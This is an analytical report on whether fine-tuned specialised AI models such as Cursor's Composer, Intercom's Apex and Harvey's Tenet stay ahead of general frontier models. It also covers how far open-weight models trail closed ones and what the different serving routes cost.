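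In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its own models on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The company had trained o1-ioi further on programming for the olympiad, and its engineers had designed a procedure for generating thousands of programs and choosing which to submit. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points. The general model o3, announced about four months after the olympiad, scored 396 on the same problems under the same limit, enough for a gold medal, without the hand-made procedure. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning, including practice at programming as part of its general training.

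The legal AI company Harvey lost a lead in the same way. According to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*, general reasoning models were beating Harvey's fine-tuned legal model on the company's own benchmark by mid-2025. Harvey dropped the model and built software that chooses among several general ones, but a year later it was training models again.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor released Composer 2, a model for coding agents, in March 2026. It is specialised but not small, since its base model, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion weights. As Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, the company continued pre-training on a mixture dominated by code, then used reinforcement learning inside a copy of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. These are the scores in per cent, with the developers' own figures in brackets where they differ:

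| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, its base model | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |

GPT-5.4 beat Cursor's Composer 2 on all three tests, but Composer 2 was close to the frontier and cost much less to run.

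Training raised the score by 25 points on CursorBench, but by less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual, if the score Kimi's developer reported for its own model is correct. CursorBench tasks come from the sessions of Cursor's engineers, and the training imitated Cursor sessions, so the test closely resembles the training. Cursor argues that taking tasks from these sessions makes the benchmark more realistic. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the request is much shorter and vaguer. This gives Cursor's customers good reason to trust the benchmark, but it is a poor guide to whether the model would write better code in another company's tool.

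The general models also ran in an unfamiliar harness. GPT-5.4 scored almost nine points lower on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness than OpenAI reported. Part of the gap came from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked five tasks that Cursor counted as failures.

Cursor did take a narrow lead in May with Composer 2.5, trained from the same base. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that it scored 63.2% on an updated CursorBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 61.6% and GPT-5.5 at 59.2% on their default settings, though Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% at its maximum effort. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind both rivals on several independent coding benchmarks. Within weeks it lost its CursorBench lead to Anthropic's Fable 5, which was out by June and scored 70.6% on its default setting in Cursor's own table.

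The price advantage held up better. In the next version of the benchmark, Cursor put Composer 2.5 at 56.1% and $0.44 per task. The cheapest general model to match that score was GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.82. Fable 5 reached 70.5%, but at $17.32. The same table shows that newer general models can overtake a tuned one. Kimi K3, a later model from the developer of Composer's base, scored up to 60.8% with no training by Cursor, though it cost several times as much per task. By CursorBench 4.1, general models from Google and Anthropic held all top ten places in Cursor's ranking.

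### Intercom's customer-service model

Intercom measures its Fin agent by resolution rate, the share of customers' problems it settles without a human. According to figures Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 69.6%. Fin handles over two million conversations a week, so a two-point increase would resolve about 40,000 more each week.

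General models had written Fin's answers since the product began, so Intercom had years to fit its prompts and retrieval to them. A careless prompt is therefore a less likely explanation for the result than it is for LoRA Land's. But Intercom did not test against the newest Opus, although Cursor's report from the same month included Opus 4.6. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the test, because it depends on Intercom's customers.

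Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0 there, which was by then several versions old. The customer would probably have gained some of those seven points by switching to a newer Claude model.

Intercom has kept retraining its models. According to Fin's documentation, Apex 2.0 achieved 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and produced 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements). Intercom also reports there that a new model for multi-step requests beat Sonnet 5, the best general model it tried for that work. The company therefore still reports a lead over a later generation of general models, but with a new model of its own and on a different task.

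### Two attempts at legal work

The Financial Times's legal example used Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). In each task, an agent receives a client's documents and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a report on which contracts a takeover would affect. Experts wrote dozens of criteria for each task, and the work must meet all of them to pass.

Fireworks trained Kimi K2.6 on successful attempts at tasks from the benchmark used to test it. The trained model passed 15 of 100 tasks, up from 11 before training, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14. With only 100 tasks, a difference of one is well within chance. The whole run cost $84 with the trained model and $954 with Claude, but this saving came from the low price of the open-weight model, not from training, since the untuned Kimi K2.6 cost $75.

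In the same experiment, Fireworks also tested a system without fine-tuning, in which GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, could call Opus 4.7 for advice. It averaged less than one call per task and passed 18 tasks for $368. That is too close to 15 to be a clear win, but it is at least as good as the result from training.

For its next attempt, Tenet, Harvey worked with Fireworks to train adapters throughout Kimi K3 on about 1,750 legal tasks, using roughly 150 of NVIDIA's B300 chips for two months. Fireworks AI reports that the share of held-out LAB tasks passed rose from 10.8% to 19.7%, a much larger gain than in the first experiment. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, this put Tenet second on LAB, behind a general model. Tenet came first on a set of 50 contract tasks, but it beat Kimi K3 there by two percentage points, or about one task.

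Harvey built its training tasks to the same pattern as LAB's, so the better evidence comes from tests Tenet was not trained for. Tenet beat Kimi K3's published scores on two of these. On one, though, Kimi K3 rose from 58.8% to 67.5% when Harvey ran it in its own harness, and Harvey used the lower figure in its main comparison. The harness therefore accounts for part of Tenet's apparent gain. The comparison is cleaner in Harvey's work on company takeovers, where Harvey tested GLM-5.2 in the same new harness before and after training. The model met 46.1% of the criteria before training and 60.1% afterwards. No frontier model or standard coding agent that Harvey tested passed 43.8%, but those did not use the new harness.

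Independent testers have since run newer general models on LAB. In November, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Argon first at 27.1%. Meta's Muse Ember scored 25.0% at 12 cents per task, while untuned Kimi K3 scored 12.9% at $4.14. Tenet is not in the ranking, and the test has changed since Harvey used it. If Tenet still scored nine points above Kimi K3, it would reach about 22%, behind both Argon and Ember.

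Claude Fable 5.2 ranked oddly low for one of the strongest general models, scoring 5.0%. This may be because some developers trained their models on tasks like LAB's, most of which Harvey has made public. That would fit Andrew Ng's view that general models have a long list of abilities, each trained separately.

The ranking also depends on how the work is marked. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work that contains a serious hallucination. OpenAI's Astra for Law comes first at 20.8%, ahead of the best general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 15.0%. When OpenAI launched Astra for Law in September, Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US* described it as the general GPT-6 Astra combined with an index of American law and tailored instructions. In OpenAI's own test at the time, it scored 54% on legal research questions, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with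 ordinary web search. OpenAI chose to specialise its model through context even though it owned the weights.

### Bridgewater's two experiments

Bridgewater's result is harder to dismiss. Its base model, Qwen3-235B, scored only 44.8% on the fund's document-filtering tasks before training, according to Anaconda's *A hedge fund beat every frontier model it tested*. Training raised the score to 84.7% and, unlike in the legal experiment, turned a cheap model that was useless for the job into one that worked. The trained model cost 13.8 times less per task than the frontier model. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that the rival at 78.2% was GPT-5.5, a recent model when the fund published in June 2026.

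The win depended on skilled training. With a standard form of reinforcement learning, the model fell short of the 80% that investors said they needed. The researchers then reordered the tasks so that each training step dealt with only one of the six, and adopted a different formula for updating the weights. Thinking Machines credits these changes with gains of 12.1% and 10.1%. By those figures, leaving out either change would have put the tuned model behind a well-prompted GPT-5.5. A company with a less expert team might have run the same project and concluded that fine-tuning didn't work.

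Bridgewater also does not report trying the Medprompt approach with GPT-5.5, so it is unclear how much better the model would have done with it. The investors' rulings would have been ideal examples to put in the prompts.

In August, Bridgewater (2026) published a second comparison, on turning plain-language questions into database queries. It trained Kimi K2.6 on a corrected version of a public dataset, with an automatic check on the model's answers. The model scored 88.55%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Bridgewater attributes the gain to removing labelling errors from the training data. The test was a corrected version of the same benchmark, so training may also have taught the model the benchmark's conventions. Any frontier developer could clean up the same data, so there is little reason to expect this lead to last.

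### How long the leads lasted

The table compares the models only on accuracy. It gives the time from the specialised model's first published result to the first better result from a general model. For o1-ioi, it gives the time from the olympiad to the announcement of o3.

| Specialised model | General model that beat it | Who measured | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Outside researchers | None |
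| Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Microsoft | About six months |
| o1-ioi | o3 | OpenAI | About four months |
| Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 | Cursor | None |
| Composer 2.5, default settings | Fable 5 | Cursor | Weeks |
| Kimi K2.6 tuned for law | The Opus after 4.7 | Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor's account | None |
| Apex 1.0 | Unknown | Intercom | Unknown |
| Bridgewater's document filter | Unknown | Bridgewater | Unknown |

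The two unknowns matter most because in both, a company trained a model on information that no general developer has. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor suggest that this could make Bridgewater's advantage more durable, and they may be right. But neither case can yet count as a lasting lead, because the published comparisons for Apex 1.0 and the document filter include only general models from spring 2026 or earlier, and general models have improved a great deal since.

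The table also slightly understates what specialised models can do, because most of them had fixed weights while their rivals kept improving. Cursor and Intercom retrain their models, so customers get a series of models, each of which may catch up again. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on what each round costs and how soon a better base model arrives.

### What helps a lead last

The case for fine-tuning is strongest when the training data is private. In medicine, law and competitive programming, the specialised models learned mainly from material that developers of general models could also get, and the general models caught up. But the private data must also contain something that a good prompt can't supply, as Bridgewater's labels seem to. A private handbook doesn't meet this condition, because a company can put it in the context.

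The database experiment suggests that training works better when results can be checked, but this does not keep a specialised model ahead of general ones. Programs are among the easiest outputs to check, and general models quickly overtook o1-ioi and Composer 2.5. Frontier developers can use the same kind of check at a far larger scale. Checking helps a specialised model most when the results are private, such as whether an Intercom customer was satisfied.

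Stable, heavy demand makes retraining more practical. Intercom handles two million conversations a week, so it can spread the cost of retraining across many uses and collect fresh data as it goes, which makes even a two-point gain worth having. A task that changes every few months, or comes up only a few hundred times a year, offers neither benefit.

A specialised model may keep its lead where answers are needed quickly, even if a general model is more accurate, because the general model's answer arrives too late to use. Intercom sells a lighter version of Apex for phone calls that answers 24% faster than its predecessor. A frontier model that needs two minutes to solve a coding problem, as in C3 AI's test, is too slow for phone calls. Specialised models compete there with small general models, and Muse Ember's results on legal work suggest that these are improving quickly too.

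Few of the conditions that favour a specialised model apply to the contract firm. It can write down most of its rules, only its lawyers can judge a redline, and it reviews a few hundred contracts a month, none of which needs an immediate answer. If it trained a model that beat the best general models this winter, the record so far suggests it would fall behind again by summer.

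## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Most recent specialised models started from open weights. Bridgewater, Cursor and Harvey all used them, and OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning has left fewer closed models to train. But the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, so part of the improvement from training only closes the gap with rivals that simply prompt a frontier model.

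How large a part depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, mainly because researchers use different tests and measure the lag differently.

### Counting the months

The simplest method takes the best open-weight model and looks for the first closed model that did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3, 2026, with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was 93 days. If $O(t)$ is the best open-weight score on day $t$ and $C(u)$ is the best closed score on day $u$, then

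$$\text{backward lag} = t - \min\{u : C(u) \ge O(t)\}$$

The lag was 64 days on November 4, when Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

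A forward-looking measure starts from the best closed model and asks how long open-weight models will take to match it:

$$\text{forward lag} = \min\{u : O(u) \ge C(t)\} - t$$

By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the closed record to 368. Nobody can calculate the forward lag for that score yet, because no open-weight model has reached it.

The backward and forward lags can describe the same event. When DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview in January 2025, the 130-day gap between them was the backward lag for that month and the forward lag for the previous September. On any single date, though, the two lags usually differ because open and closed models improve at different speeds.

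Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate used data from the research nonprofit METR on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If 4.4 months is the backward lag (the time since closed models were at open models' current level), closed models were ahead by 4.4/5.5, or 0.8 of a doubling. At their own faster pace, open models would cover that distance in 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months, which is the forward lag. The forward lag would be the longer of the two if open models progressed more slowly than closed ones.

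Averages of past forward lags can also mislead because they exclude closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet. The figures for recent closed models therefore include only those that were matched quickly.

A company choosing a base model today needs the backward lag, which is the age of the frontier model it can expect to match before doing any training of its own. The forward lag matters to a company deciding whether to wait for a better base.

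### Three months, then four

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of about three months, or seven points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and eight points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

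The change from three months to four is too small to show that the lag is growing. The 90% confidence interval for the earlier estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, averaging the lag over capability levels in the first and over days in the second. The lag also varied widely during the earlier period. Open-weight models took about 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, but in 2024 Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini.

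Both estimates favour open-weight models, because Epoch counts a statistical tie as catching up. For the May figure, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

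### Public questions flatter open-weight models

A model's score on a public test rises by more than its ability when its developer trains it toward the test or fails to remove the questions from its training data. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, where this is harder, and that its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

A comparison of individual benchmarks shows how much this could matter. One method measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 50%, to when an open-weight model does. In May 2026, this gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones.

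Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can make a model perform slightly worse. Some of the private tests were also partly exposed to closed developers, which could have raised their models' scores. Still, the lag on a company's own work is probably closer to the lag on private tests, because nobody has trained a base model on that company's tasks.

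Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October 2026, with similar results. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the score. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points on the previous version and by 12 on version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models anyone could download scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

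The models had not changed, but the new index removed points that developers had gained by preparing for familiar public tests. It also gave more weight to long agentic tasks, and open-weight models may really be weaker at those. One of the widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions from many disciplines, where Kimi scored 37% and Opus 68%. Artificial Analysis does not class that test as private, but it was new, and a new test works much like a private one until developers have had time to prepare for it.

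Before the redesign, the gap had been narrowing. In April, the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of its index, with harder agent tasks meant to separate frontier models better. Even so, by September Mozilla put the gap at only three points. Some of the narrowing was probably real, since Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July. But the index was built largely on public questions, so a narrow gap on it should be treated with some suspicion.

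Specialist tests also tend to show longer lags than general indexes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared how well GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and earlier closed models could attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

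AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests.

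A similar lag appears outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Whether the gap is closing

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka's calculation with the company's Progress Index gave a lag of 93 days.

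Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had not taken the forecast very seriously. When he repeated the exercise for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on the coding index, but had fallen slightly further behind on most other measures. A company that wants to train a coding agent can therefore start from open-weight models that trail the frontier in coding by less than the average lag.

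The starting date also affects the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag on the main index peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026. But across the 17 benchmarks in the public and private comparison, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. V3 and R1 came out within about a month of each other, so moving the starting date slightly can turn a shrinking lag into a growing one.

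Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue against using a single trend line to measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier. They divide the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use different benchmarks for each. At the start of an era, a closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead. Other developers then work out how it was done and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before.

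This forward-looking measure records how long open-weight models took to match the *first* closed model of each era. By then, closed developers have usually released something better. Open-weight models can therefore match each era's first model faster and still trail the best model on the market by a steady lag, if closed developers are also speeding up. Faster matching still helps a company choosing a base model, because a new kind of ability, such as working as an agent, reaches open weights sooner than it used to.

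The main estimates are as follows:

| What was measured | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Nine public benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | May 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Average of 18 measures, Dborin | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
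| Cyber tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of task, Mozilla, as reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Progress Index, Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy, but the report's estimate is close to Epoch's. Four to five months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability on well-known tests. For an unfamiliar task, a company would be wiser to assume six months or more.

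### How much a specialised model has to gain

The lag helps to show how good a specialised model must be to stay ahead of general ones. Suppose the base model starts $g$ points behind the frontier and training adds $G$ points. The specialised model then leads by $G - g$. If the frontier gains $v$ points a month and the company retrains after $T$ months, the lead just before retraining is $G - g - vT$. The model stays ahead for the whole period only if

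$$G > g + vT$$

If the gap is eight points, the frontier advances two points a month and the model is retrained every six months, training must add more than 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 points. That is about the distance on Epoch's index between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a year apart.

The rate of two points a month, which comes from dividing Epoch's eight-point gap by its four-month lag, is probably too high. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a rise of about one point a month. The two rates differ largely because Epoch's four-month figure counts statistical ties. Dividing the gap by the six-month lag from the stricter test gives 1.3 points a month.

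These are the gains that training would need to exceed, in index points, if the gap is eight:

| Time between retrainings | Frontier gains 1 point a month | Frontier gains 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 | 14 |
| 6 months | 14 | 20 |
| 12 months | 20 | 32 |

Frequent retraining reduces only the part of the requirement that comes from frontier progress. A company that retrained every week would still have to make up the eight points each time, unless it could train a frontier model. $T$ is measured from when the company chooses a base model, so it includes preparation time. If preparation takes three months and the company then uses the model for six, $T$ is nine months and the requirement at two points a month rises to 26 points.

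The leading general model also changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A company that tests its specialised model against the leader at launch will probably face a different leader by the next quarter.

The condition is more useful as a way of thinking than as a forecast, because a general index is only a rough measure of performance on any one task. A gain of twenty points on Epoch's scale does not correspond to any fixed improvement in reviewing contracts. Artificial Analysis likewise warns that its index may not apply to every use. Artificial Analysis tests models with clear instructions but no worked examples, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would learn from a firm's past reviews.

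A company can get a better answer by measuring all the quantities on its own work. On Bridgewater's document-filtering tasks, for example, the base model started 33.4 percentage points behind the best frontier model, and training added 39.9 points, which put it 6.5 points ahead. That lead would last 13 months if frontier models improved on those tasks by half a point a month, and just over three months if they improved by two points a month. The contract firm could estimate its own $v$ cheaply by keeping a set of old clauses and running every new frontier model on them.

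### The best open-weight model may not be usable

All these estimates use the best open-weight model, which a company may be unable to run or train. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends serving it on at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A company using its own modest hardware is therefore much further behind the frontier than these estimates suggest, though it can rent larger machines.

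The figure for a single chip looks pessimistic. In August, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the Qwen model needs about 54 gigabytes, which fits on one large data-centre chip. It would also be far cheaper to train than Kimi. But its score comes from an older version of the index, so some of it may reflect preparation for public tests.

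Licences limit the choice further. @IT (2026) summarises a September analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers were keeping more control over their largest models. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.8 under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version. Meta, which once led the field with Llama, did not release the weights of Muse Spark. A law firm that wants to sell a service built on one of these models first has to check whether the licence allows it.

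Such licences may not all hold up in court, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights. Few companies will want to build a product that depends on how that question is settled.

Developers may also announce a model well before they release its weights. RedMonk found that Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14 days, while American developers often take more than 100. The delays have grown overall, and are increasingly due to commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. Customers can already use the model through its developer when it is announced, but a lag measured from that date would leave out the wait for the weights. Raschka avoids this by counting from the day the weights become public.

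The supply of new open-weight base models depends on companies that often have no obvious way to profit from giving them away. NVIDIA hopes its open models will sell chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract customers to their clouds. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such established business, though both benefit from Chinese state support, including a fund of about $8 billion. Only a handful of developers release open models near the frontier, so the lag could grow quickly if investors or the state lost interest, or if a developer decided that its best model was worth more closed.

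### Distillation and computing power

Distillation from stronger models helps followers catch up. Companies routinely distil their own models, as Google did to make its open Gemma models from Gemini. Distilling a competitor's model without permission usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, which closed developers tend to rely on instead of copyright.

If closed developers got better at detecting and blocking distillation, open-weight models would probably take longer to catch up. It is hard to say how much longer, because a developer accused of distillation has little reason to disclose how much of its training data came from a rival. Cloutier and colleagues treat distillation as one of several ways advances spread, along with reverse engineering, and expect no advance to stay secret for good.

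Open-weight developers have also used much less computing power than the leading closed ones. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch's index, 148.2 for Kimi and 147.4 for Grok.

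DeepSeek's models also improved with little extra training computation. Between V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 in December 2025, their score on the index rose by 13 points, while the estimated training computation rose by only about a quarter. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data, possibly including distilled data.

A follower can use less computation because it knows which ideas worked and does not have to repeat the failures. So a shortage of chips has not stopped open-weight developers from staying within several months of the frontier. The shortage might hold them back if future advances require far more computation and copying the results takes nearly as much. More chips would help open-weight developers most in that case.

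### What governments and closed developers might do

The US government could lengthen the lag for American companies by restricting Chinese models. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and suggested it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using their models. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models. By that weekend, 235 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI, had signed it.

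According to Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model on December 3 was Amazon's Ergo, at 323 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier. If a ban had forced an American company to replace Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo, the company would have gone from about three months behind the frontier to about six. It might also have lost the right to use any specialised model it had already trained from Chinese weights.

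A ban might also encourage American developers to release better models. American companies had fewer strong alternatives until Ergo's weights came out on December 1. But new models take time to build, so a ban would almost certainly lengthen the lag at first.

Safety rules could affect open-weight models from any country. AISI points out that developers can't monitor the use of weights they have released, fix their safeguards or take them back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews had so far covered certain closed models but no open ones. If governments extended such reviews to open-weight models, developers might release them later or hold back the most capable versions.

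Closed developers also hold models back, which makes the lag harder to interpret. Epoch and Raschka can compare only publicly available models, and both note that the leading labs may have stronger ones in private. Open-weight models would trail those unreleased models by more than any of the estimates.

For a company deciding whether to train its own model, that hidden lead matters less than it might seem, because its competitors can't rent an unreleased model either. If closed developers delay their releases while open-weight developers keep going, the public gap will shrink and specialised models will keep their leads for longer. Open-weight developers would also progress more slowly, because they couldn't get the strongest models' answers to distil from. The danger for the company is a sudden release. A lab that had waited six months could raise the public frontier by six months' progress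 in a day, which might wipe out a specialised model's comfortable lead.

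## What each route costs

A specialised model that only matches a frontier model's accuracy can still be worth training if it is much cheaper to run. In the published comparisons, specialised models usually kept their price advantage longer than their lead in accuracy. A company pays for a general model by the request, but for a specialised model it must also pay for data, training and testing, and often for hosting, however few requests it makes. Which option is cheaper therefore depends on the number of requests and on which general model the company would otherwise use.

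### Paying for the same prompt again and again

Providers of general models charge by the token, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the input rate, 8,000 tokens of standing instructions add 6.4 cents to each request that includes them.

Prompt caching removes most of this expense. The provider stores the model's KV cache for the instructions and reuses it for the next request. Each token's entry in the cache depends on all the text before it, so the saving ends at the first token that differs from the old prompt. A law firm should therefore put its playbook first and the new clause last. A date at the top of the prompt would prevent reuse of everything after it once the date changed.

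For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes, or $16 for an hour. Reading it back costs $0.20 per million, or 2.5% of the normal input price, compared with 10% for most older Claude models. Five-minute storage saves money once a single later request uses the text. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra at $0.40 per million tokens, with storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours.

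Caching also shortens the wait for an answer, and companies can pay for more speed. Fable's fast mode generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second for twice the price. OpenAI's Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait.

### One task, served three ways

Suppose each request contains 8,000 tokens of standing instructions and 500 tokens of new input, and the model writes 300 tokens in reply. A company could send each request to a frontier model, a cheap general model, or a small model it has tuned on the task. Suppose the tuned model has learned most of the instructions, so its prompts need only 200 tokens of them.

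For the tuned model, the table uses the price that Fireworks AI charges for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the cheapest language model on its main list, at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Fireworks serves adapters by the token only on selected base models, so this assumes that Nemotron is one of them and that the adapter costs nothing extra. All figures are dollars per 1,000 requests:

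| Model | Instructions | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | 64.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 80.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cached | 1.60 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 17.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cached | 3.20 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 19.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, cached | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Small tuned model, short prompt | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.095 |

Caching cuts the cost of Fable by 78%. The instructions then account for only 9% of the bill, so tuning a model just to shorten its prompt saves little. Switching to a smaller model saves more, and Haiku provides nearly all of that saving without any training. Haiku costs 63 times less than Fable, and the tuned model costs about three times less than Haiku.

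The argument for short prompts has weakened considerably for OpenAI's customers. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, so with the 200-token prompt it would cost $5.70 per 1,000 requests. At OpenAI's September list prices, its recommended replacement for GPT-4.1, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $0.28 with the full 8,000 tokens of instructions, a twentieth as much.

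The table leaves out reasoning tokens, which providers normally bill as output. If Fable wrote 2,000 of them before each answer, that would add $80 per 1,000 requests and make a tuned model that answers directly look much cheaper by comparison. The table also assumes that every model does the job well enough, so Haiku's price matters only if the model passes the company's tests.

### What a tuned model costs before its first request

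The training run is often the smallest expense. If the company trains three times on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it processes 30 million tokens. Fireworks charges $4.10 per million tokens to train the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.8, so the run would cost about $123, compared with just under $1,000 for the much larger Kimi K3.

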